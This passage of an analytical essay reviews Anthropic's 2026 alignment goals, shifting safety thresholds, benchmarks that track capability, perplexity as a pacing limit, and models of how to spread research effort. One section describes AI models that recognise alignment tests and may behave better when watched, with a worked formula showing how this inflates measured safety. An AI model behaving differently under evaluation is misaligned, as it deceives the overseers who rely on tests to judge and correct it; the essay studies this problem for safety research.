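The comparison was narrower than the goal, which also covered chemical weapons. The best single submission is also an imperfect stand-in for a crowd, which might find ten different ways past a filter where the system finds one very good one. Anthropic judged its own comparison and plans to publish more detail. On this evidence, it met the milestone and got what it wanted, a better way to find weaknesses. The result doesn't show how many weaknesses remain, and it concerns people who misuse a model, not a model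 with bad aims of its own.

By 19 October Anthropic had completed or retired five of its February goals.

| Goal | First target date | What happened | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 | Met |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal | Met |
| Ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two chosen by 2 April, but the first deadline within them moved from 15 May to 30 September | Met, then redefined |
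| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July | Met |
| Upholding Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired in October | Partly met, then dropped |

Anthropic reasonably delayed the security project to free resources for a broader security upgrade, which it expected to do more good. When the new date came, the company said it had "broadly achieved" the main parts. It had built trial versions of its systems under extreme security, but had put other work ahead of the physical controls it had planned. It also made one goal harder by adding data-centre and platform security to the broader upgrade, which is due in July 2027.

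One of the new policy goals is almost impossible to fail, because it commits Anthropic to publishing, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for how governments could influence the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against publishing one.

### The goal for alignment

The Roadmap's only goal listed under alignment fared worst. Anthropic had promised to keep its published constitution consistent with the one it trains Claude on, and to check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. It had also promised to assess important new models with interpretability and other methods, and to test those assessments on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

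Most of these were actions for Anthropic to take rather than results to achieve. The closest to a result was a long-term goal that Claude should rarely commit egregious violations of the constitution unless a user had jailbroken it. That goal had no target date and covered only violations that Claude itself could detect.

In July Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public constitution from 90 days after a relevant internal update to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the updated text. If the company revised the constitution internally on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 August. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new rule makes more sense, since the public mainly needs to know what the models in use were trained on, but it is also easier to meet.

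In October Anthropic reported that it had kept its constitution current and used interpretability in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It also said it had tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models less thoroughly than it intended. Its check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later rerun found nothing either.

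How reassuring this is depends on how likely the check was to catch a real conflict. If the data contained three serious conflicts, a check with a 90 percent chance of catching each one would miss all three once in a thousand times, while a check with a 10 percent chance would miss all three 73 percent of the time. Researchers can estimate that chance by planting flawed examples and counting how many the check catches, much as Anthropic tests its audits on misaligned models.

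Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October to think about "which goals are most effective for alignment", and has not yet replaced it. This is more honest than inventing a replacement, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic thinks that AI could fully automate, or at least dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. In the Roadmap's May version, Anthropic (2026) said it expected to be consistently carrying out systematic alignment audits by then. The October version still contains that expectation but no longer includes the goal that was supposed to produce the audits.

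### A promise without a date

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five headings, the first of which is the company's aim that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. This goal, Anthropic's broadest for alignment, has never had a target date. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, promises a yearly account of how Anthropic defines success and "the concrete proof of our progress".

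Amodei's examples of progress in the foreword are mostly about benefits. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day. People defending computer systems have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. A company can't similarly count the irreversible harms that its alignment research prevented.

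Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, titled one part of his reply "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". Anthropic presents its own heading as an aim, so the contradiction is partly grammatical. His wider criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is harder to answer. He thinks Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. If the problems are difficult but within the range of its approaches, the company is doing well. If they are far beyond that range, "things look rather grim for everyone". A yearly list of completed work could look the same in both cases. None of the four fates applies to this goal, because it has no date or test by which Anthropic could miss it.

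### Thresholds that moved

Unlike most milestones, which mark progress, a threshold marks approaching danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, named levels of ability that would require stronger protections, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. According to complaints listed by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and summarised by Mowshowitz, it dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

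Anthropic defended the new version by saying that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had also hoped that the thresholds would help people agree about the risks of AI, but they had done so only to a limited extent. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice had largely fulfilled its other hope, that companies would have to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told Calvin that the changes were necessary for flexibility.

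Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sympathises with a company that doesn't know what all its red lines will be, but thinks it's a bad sign if the company can't state any. He also notes that Anthropic calls the Roadmap's targets public goals, not commitments. Anthropic is right that a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But when a company redefines a threshold as its own models get close, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so to measure better or because the old threshold was inconvenient. They would have more reason to trust the new threshold if someone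 outside the company had to approve it.

### Benchmarks that rise with capability

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, avoids some of this trouble because anyone can run it, but a safety benchmark may measure only a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart, Adam Khoja and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything else. The title is their term for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

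They first collected the scores of dozens of language models on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. From these they calculated the weighted combination of scores that best accounted for the differences between models, which captured about three-quarters of the variation. This gave each model a single capability score. They then ranked the models by that score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

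*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models come first, second, third and fourth in capability, and the middle two swap places on a safety test, then Σ*d*² = 2 and *ρ* = 0.8.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. For calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score, a popular measure that also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of about 0.95, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only about 0.2. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

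A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful, because more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. But if a funder pays a safety team to raise the score, the team may meet its milestone without adding much safety, because the company's ordinary work would have produced the same gains. A portfolio manager should therefore look for problems that don't shrink as models become more capable.

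Since then, developers have relied more on staged situations, such as Anthropic's automated audits. A model can't pass these just by knowing more facts, but it may pass by recognizing that the situation is staged. More capable models are likely to be better at that too.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. The figure matters if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

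Suppose a model recognises a test with probability *p*. It misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The rate the testers see is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 10 percent of the time otherwise, testers will see it misbehave 5 percent of the time when it recognises half the tests. If a newer model recognises 96 percent of them, testers will see 0.4 percent. The company could then report a twelvefold improvement without cheating, even though the newer model behaved no better outside tests.

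Researchers therefore need to find out whether *a* and *b* differ. They probably did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often after Lindsey's team suppressed its internal representation of being tested. Records of ordinary use also provide evidence, because nobody has staged them, but a company can't wait for a rare disaster to appear in them.

In its August report, Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

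That would weaken the assessment most directly. It could also weaken the first ground, because much of what Anthropic knows about earlier models also comes from tests. Four supporting arguments are much less reassuring if the same mistake could undermine several of them. Still, critics can challenge a written argument step by step, which they can't do with a single score.

### A dispute over a yardstick

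While Anthropic was looking for better alignment goals, OpenAI proposed a measure of how fast AI was advancing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested using Pachocki's measure for these limits.

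Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the *N* tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a random choice among about 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

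*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. It can also reveal a change of pace. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. From these figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. This means perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to falling about 14 percent a year.

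Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers and actions, which can greatly increase its capabilities. For example, according to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

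A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among models whose weights are public, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. On these figures, a limit would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, which might improve faster if a limit made them concentrate on methods it didn't restrict.

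Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so was bad at predicting ordinary text. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million where a normal model would give one in two. The average loss would rise by ln(500,000)/200, or about 0.066, which would hide about three years of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026.

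Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety argument. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses advances outside pretraining, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. That seems right, because if the only limit were on perplexity, companies could comply while their models became more powerful by other means.

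Pachocki's proposal requires a measure of alignment as well as a measure of capability. Companies would wait at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". Perplexity can't show whether they have reached it, because an honest model and a deceptive one may predict text equally well. The companies would have to agree on a test of progress in alignment, and Anthropic had retired its own alignment goal a month earlier because it wasn't sure what to aim for.

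## Why spreading effort can beat concentrating it

Anthropic is unsure which alignment goals to set, which is a good reason for it to try several approaches at once. Economists and philosophers of science have studied when this works better than putting everyone on the most promising idea. Spreading effort does better in many of their models, but in some cases it leaves a field with no useful results.

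### Several attempts at one goal

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If five independent attempts each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The programme as a whole will probably succeed even though each attempt will probably fail. But if a single flaw would ruin all five, they are hardly better than one.

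Each extra attempt adds less than the one before. If attempts are independent and each has a 20 percent chance of success, the first adds 20 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds, the fifth adds about 8 and the tenth less than 3. If success is worth 20 times the cost of an attempt, a sponsor should pay for seven such attempts, but only four if each has a 50 percent chance. So a hard goal usually justifies more attempts than an easy one, unless the odds are so poor that even the first attempt isn't worth its cost.

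A sponsor can fund several attempts at first, then choose which to continue once early work shows which design is best. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the US Air Force should run rival projects in the early, cheap stages of development. He made the general case in a 1961 journal article.

Suppose a new aircraft could cost anything from $500 million to $1.5 billion, with every figure equally likely, and a prototype reveals the true cost. With one design, the Air Force should expect to pay $1 billion. With *n* designs, it can expect the cheapest to cost

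$500 million + $1,000 million / (*n* + 1).

Two designs bring this down to $833 million, and six bring it down to $643 million. If each prototype costs $20 million, it pays to build six, but if each costs $100 million, it pays to build only two. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) also finds that the best number of trials falls as the cost of each rises, when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest. Nelson thought the case for rival designs was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best and could build prototypes cheaply.

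### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, kept funding competing candidates well past the cheap stages of development. It began in May 2020 and backed six main candidates, two each of mRNA, viral-vector and protein vaccines. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that the body uses to make one of the virus's proteins, which the immune system learns to recognise. A viral-vector vaccine delivers such instructions inside a different, harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself. At the time, no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for general use.

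The US government paid for COVID-19 vaccine factories and doses before the trials had finished. If a vaccine failed, the money was lost, but if it worked, people could have it within days. The government took less risk with Pfizer, which paid for its own development. The $1.95 billion order for 100 million Pfizer doses depended on regulators authorising the vaccine.

| Type | Developer | What happened in the United States |
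|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | Authorised on 11 December 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | Authorised on 18 December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | Authorised in February 2021, later restricted because of rare blood clots |
| Viral vector | Oxford and AstraZeneca | Never authorised, though many other countries used it |
| Protein | Novavax | Authorised in July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | Delayed by a weak response in older adults, never authorised |

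The two mRNA vaccines were about 95 percent effective and arrived within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. A planner who had to pick one type of vaccine in May 2020 might well have preferred one with a longer record. Picking a single mRNA company would also have been risky. CureVac, which was not one of the six, made an mRNA vaccine that was only about 48 percent effective.

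Keeping six rivals going through the most expensive stage is usually wasteful. But Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day by December 2020, and the programme's cost, more than $10 billion, was small compared with the damage from a few more months of the pandemic. Groves had reasoned the same way when he built rival uranium plants.

But the candidates weren't fully independent. One factory in Baltimore made both viral-vector vaccines. In early 2021, its workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with an ingredient of AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses.

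### Dividing a fixed number of people

Operation Warp Speed could add a vaccine without taking staff from the others, because each developer had its own staff. In a field with a fixed number of researchers, everyone who joins one approach is unavailable for the rest, so spreading them across more approaches lowers each one's chance of success.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. They all agree that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and "They are still working on the problem." Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better if some had built models.

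In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)).

Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Method A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20)), and method B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/20)). If the two succeed or fail independently, the field's chances are as follows.

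| People on A | People on B | Chance A works | Chance B works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

Moving 40 people from the better method, A, to the worse one raises the field's chance of success from about 0.60 to 0.68. Those 40 people were adding only about 0.03 to method A's chance of success. Kitcher kept the algebra simple by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed. On that assumption the 60/40 split looks even better, with a chance of about 0.83.

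Putting anywhere from 50 to 80 people on A gives almost the same result, so a funder who can't estimate these probabilities precisely will lose little by guessing. The size of the field matters more. With the same two methods but fewer than about 25 researchers, everyone should work on A, because each extra person still adds more there than on B.

These results also depend on the first few people who work on a method being the most useful. Suppose instead that a method yields nothing with fewer than 80 people, and that with 80 or more, A has a 0.6 chance of success and B a 0.3 chance. If the 100 researchers divide evenly, neither method can work, whereas assigning them all to A gives a 0.6 chance. Pursuing both would take at least 160 people and raise the chance that at least one method works to 0.72.

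Kitcher considers a gentler version, in which returns rise slowly at first, speed up once a method has enough people, and then level off. Dividing people between two methods can still be best when there aren't enough to staff both fully, but if there are so few that one method could use them all, everyone should work on the better one. He also notes, crediting a colleague, that extra people can do harm, for instance by crowding a field site and disturbing the animals being studied.

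The case for a portfolio is weaker for work that is useless until it is large. An alignment method that has to be tested by training a new model from scratch may need a lot of computing power before it produces any results, while a theorist can start alone. A funder could therefore support many small theoretical projects but only one or two large experimental ones without being inconsistent.

### Will researchers spread out on their own?

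Most scientists choose their own methods, so a good division of labour has to come from those choices. Kitcher suggests that selfish chemists might divide their labour better than high-minded ones. Suppose they all want a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each person's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

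With all 100 researchers on A, each has about a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. The first to switch to B would have about a 1.5 percent chance. Others would follow until roughly 72 were working on A and 28 on B, if they ignored the possibility of both methods succeeding. This split gives the field a 0.68 chance of success, the same to two decimal places as the 60/40 split, even though each researcher was only trying to win the prize.

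Ambition won't draw researchers to a method that needs many people to get started. If B needed 30, a researcher who switched to it alone would have no chance of the prize, so everyone would stay on A. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to the new method. The director of a mission could do this too, as Oppenheimer did when he moved Los Alamos to implosion. A degree of central authority can therefore make a field more diverse.

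Scientists compete under a rule that gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that this rule helps distribute scientists efficiently among research programmes. It works especially well when a second success adds little, as when another laboratory finds the same structure for the same molecule.

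Alignment doesn't fit that condition well. A second, independent way to make a model honest could be almost as valuable as the first, because developers could, as Leike proposed, train the model with one and check it with the other. If the field gave credit only for the first method, too few people would look for the second.

Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the defence of the priority rule assumes published findings can be replicated, but the rule discourages people from trying to replicate them. A funder may therefore have to pay people to recheck influential results, such as the circuit behind superposition.

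Competition can also lead to too much duplicated work. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a probability model to show that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that competing companies may duplicate more than is worthwhile. For example, ten companies racing to build the same safety filter would make a poor portfolio because they would all be pursuing one approach.

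### Do fields need mavericks?

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) argue that a discovery rarely ends research on a topic, because scientists on related projects build on one another's results. The search for a molecule's structure is an exception, since it ends when somebody finds the structure. They modelled a topic as a landscape on a grid. Each square is one way of studying the topic, and its height is the importance of what scientists would learn there. Simulated scientists start on flat ground and look for two hills.

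"Followers" in this model prefer squares that others have already visited, while "mavericks" avoid them. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks did far better than followers, and that adding a few mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive. These results seemed to show that a field needs people who think differently.

*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports a mistake in the computer code. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the code also let them move to one of equal height. On flat ground, a follower would step onto a new square and then step back, because the old one was just as high. Most followers moved back and forth like this for the whole simulation.

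Alexander and colleagues corrected the mistake and ran the simulation again. A group of 100 followers explored 23 percent of the important squares. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers explored only 21 percent. The mavericks explored 19 percent themselves, which accounts for the group's whole improvement. They explored more per head than the followers did, but they didn't lead the followers to explore more.

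The critique doesn't undermine Kitcher's argument, because the two concern different kinds of variety. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between scientists who work on different things and scientists who choose what to work on in different ways. In Kitcher's model, scientists seeking prizes all choose in the same way but still end up on different projects. A funder who wants a portfolio needs different projects, and the corrected model gives little reason to think only contrarians can run them.

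### When news travels too fast

Even a field that divides its effort well can lose a good approach if everyone sees the same discouraging results. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that groups of scientists are sometimes more reliable when their members know less about one another's results, though they also take longer to agree.

In the simulation, doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1 percent of the time. They don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment they think is better, then updates that opinion using their own results and those of any colleagues they are in touch with. The treatments are so close that, by chance, a doctor who gives 1,000 patients the new one will see it help fewer than half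 of them about 46 percent of the time.

If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop the new treatment. They then stop collecting evidence about it and never learn that they were wrong. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, and some keep using the new treatment long enough to show that it is better.

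Zollman later used the history of stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomachs, but he had used a stain that was unsuitable for detecting them. On the usual account, doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers because of this one famous study, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

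Most researchers had already lost interest in bacteria as a cause of ulcers before Palmer's study, so the usual account is probably wrong. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports a search of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before that study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word formed from it. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't repeat their results. Surgeons could also treat ulcers fairly well by cutting a nerve that controls stomach acid.

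Radomski and colleagues looked only at journals in English, so the bacterial explanation may have had more supporters elsewhere. They also note that publicity can expose a mistake as well as spread it, and they doubt that historians will easily find a better example of too much communication. The ulcer story still shows that a field can neglect a correct idea for decades. A rival treatment that worked tolerably may have done more harm than Palmer did, because it gave doctors less reason to keep looking for the cause.

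Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor ran the simulation at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings and found that its result is fragile too (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. It also shrank when there were more doctors or more patients in each round. With 100 doctors and the original treatments, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.1 percent of the time, in 20 rounds on average. The ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

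Poor communication therefore helps only when a few people are comparing nearly equal methods with little data. Parts of alignment research may well be like this, since some approaches have only a few dozen researchers and their experiments are hard to interpret. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies than keeping people uninformed. Some researchers could keep testing the less popular method, or the field could demand more data before dropping a method. They also cite a similar model in which some participants only want to win others over to their view. Well-connected groups did better in that model, which matters for alignment because companies report on the safety of their own products.

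In every version of the model that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a group needs a variety of opinions for a while before it agrees. A funder can protect that variety without restricting what anyone reads by giving a few teams money that doesn't depend on the latest results.

### Recognising success

A field gains from a second method only if people can tell when it has worked. Kitcher assumes they can, since the chemists can recognize whether any answer they get is right or wrong. This assumption is the most doubtful one for alignment, and it matters even more for a portfolio than for a single project.

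Kitcher makes a similar assumption about rival theories. Suppose one of two theories is true, and the probabilities are *q*₁ for the first and *q*₂ for the second. If everyone backs the first, the field gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false, so the plan is worth (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁ on average. If the field divides, whichever theory is true overcomes its difficulties with probability *p*, and settling the matter this way is worth *u*₂. Dividing is better when

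*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁.

If *u*₁ is 100, *u*₂ is 60 and *p* is one half, dividing is worth 30. Backing the favourite is worth only 10 when the odds are 55 to 45, so the field should divide, but it is worth 60 when they are 80 to 20, so the field should concentrate. This calculation relies on what Kitcher calls a "very optimistic assumption", that a false theory never overcomes all its difficulties, whereas in alignment a method that doesn't work might still pass every test.

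For example, suppose five methods each have a 20 percent chance of working. A method that doesn't work still has a 10 percent chance of passing the test, and developers pick one at random from those that pass.

| Attempts | Chance that a bad method passes | Developers adopt a working method | Developers adopt a bad method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 58% | 23% |
| 5 | 1% | 66% | 3% |

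Going from one attempt to five nearly triples both the chance of adopting a method that works and the chance of adopting one that doesn't. A sponsor might accept that risk for a new battery, since customers would soon notice a fault and the company could replace the battery. The risk would be far too great if a bad method meant losing control of a superintelligence. A better test of the methods removes most of the danger and slightly raises the chance of adopting one that works.

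Operation Warp Speed could test whether a vaccine worked. Pfizer's trial gave the vaccine to half of its more than 40,000 volunteers and a placebo to the other half. In the placebo group, 162 people fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group. Unlike the virus, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested.

The models therefore support spreading effort across alignment methods when early work is cheap and nobody knows which method is best. They also suggest that better tests should get a large share of the money, since a good test makes every method in the portfolio more useful. The tests should vary too, because if every team relied on the same one, no team would notice when a method passed it without working.

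## Alignment's present portfolio, and whether its parts fail together

Alignment researchers already pursue dozens of methods, so in one sense the field has a portfolio, but it works as a hedge only if the methods would fail for different reasons. Ten methods that all need a person to recognise a good answer would all fail once the answers became too hard for people to judge.

### Arguments for spreading the work

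Nobody knows what future AI systems will be like, so Krakovna wanted research teams to start from different assumptions about them. In 2017 the teams disagreed most about how closely future systems would resemble present ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance can experiment on today's models and hope some of the lessons carry over. Those who don't expect it have more reason to work from first principles or look for designs that are safer to begin with.

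Krakovna used this argument to defend the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. On this view, a funder can support a project without finding its assumptions likely, as long as they are reasonable. Krakovna also suggested that grantmakers could filter proposals for quality and then hold a lottery, which would make it harder for reviewers to choose only projects that share their own assumptions.

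The field's history supports the argument. For years many AI safety researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning, which seemed the most likely route to general AI, and few studied the safety of other kinds of deep learning. Developers then built chatbots from language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots, so the earlier work was still useful, but the field had fewer people ready to study language models than it might have had.

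In its 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety, Anthropic described a "portfolio approach" to a different uncertainty, how hard alignment will be. The plan covers three scenarios. If alignment is easy, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and its research mostly helps people benefit from AI sooner. If alignment is of intermediate difficulty, the company tries to find safe training methods and get others to use them. It thought Constitutional AI might be enough in the easier part of this range, and that interpretability was the most promising approach in the harder part. If alignment is nearly impossible, the company's job is to collect evidence of that and persuade the world to stop developing dangerous AI.

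This plan is attractive because a failed method can still be useful. If Anthropic's tests show that its training methods don't work, it has evidence for a halt. But the company has to know which scenario it is in. It acknowledged that a model could pass very hard tests either because alignment is easy or because the model is deceiving everyone, and it hoped to use interpretability to tell these cases apart. Its interpretability team still works on tools for this, but in December 2026 the team prioritized work with nearer safety uses over a complete explanation of how models work. In the third scenario, Anthropic would also have to argue against the products that pay for its research.

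AE Studio, a software consultancy that came to alignment from work on brain-computer interfaces, thinks the field may have settled on its methods too early. It argues that researchers who keep improving today's methods may never find a better one based on a different idea. It therefore wants researchers to try many neglected ideas. Its ten examples include copying the mechanisms behind empathy in the human brain, training AI on signals from people's brains, and lobbying governments to pay for alignment research.

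Some ideas are neglected because they are bad. AE Studio partly answers this objection by saying that others might have overlooked its first example because most alignment researchers trained in mathematics or computer science and know little about recent cognitive science. Funders should ask for this kind of explanation, because it would hold whether or not the idea was any good.

### Arguments for concentrating it

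Krakovna's warning not to put "all the eggs in one basket" invites a misleading comparison with finance. Investors diversify to make their returns steadier, and many will accept a lower average return in exchange. For someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, the average reduction in risk matters, not its steadiness. Suppose one research plan is certain to cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, while another has an even chance of cutting it by 24 points or not at all. The second plan is better, because it cuts the risk by 12 points on average. A portfolio is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the total risk, which it can do when extra people would add little to the favourite method.

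Agreement among researchers may also be evidence that they are right. Suppose one of two approaches is better, and each researcher who looks into the question has a 60 percent chance of choosing it. If nine out of ten choose approach A, the odds that A is better are (0.6/0.4)⁹⁻¹, or about 26 to 1. But this calculation assumes all ten judged independently. If the nine took their view from the same paper, they count as one opinion. The tenth researcher's opinion then cancels theirs, and the odds are even.

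Real agreement usually falls somewhere in between. Arb Research quotes the theorist Abram Demski, who saw his colleagues' views diverge for most of a decade and then found they had "arrived at a shared space". Agreement reached this way is better evidence than agreement among people who never explored anything else, though Demski's colleagues had been talking to one another throughout. The field's agreement about superposition was weaker evidence, if Cammarata is right that it rested partly on one misread circuit. And even if the odds are 26 to 1 that A is the better approach, A may still be unlikely to work.

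A small field may also need everyone to work on one path if its methods yield nothing until enough people work on them. In that case, researchers should work on the kind of AI that companies are most likely to build. This argument has grown stronger since 2017 because the leading companies now build broadly similar systems. It is a good reason to focus on those systems, but researchers can still try many ways of making them safe.

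Someone with five years' experience in interpretability may do much better work there than in a neglected area, so a funder can diversify by directing newcomers to neglected areas instead of moving experienced researchers. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, a field of 1,000 people would gain 200 in a year. If 20 of them went to a method that had five researchers, it would then have 25.

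### Where the people are

Arb Research's review of the year to November 2025 divides the field into about 70 research agendas and gives staffing estimates for most of them.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models through feedback and similar training | More than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
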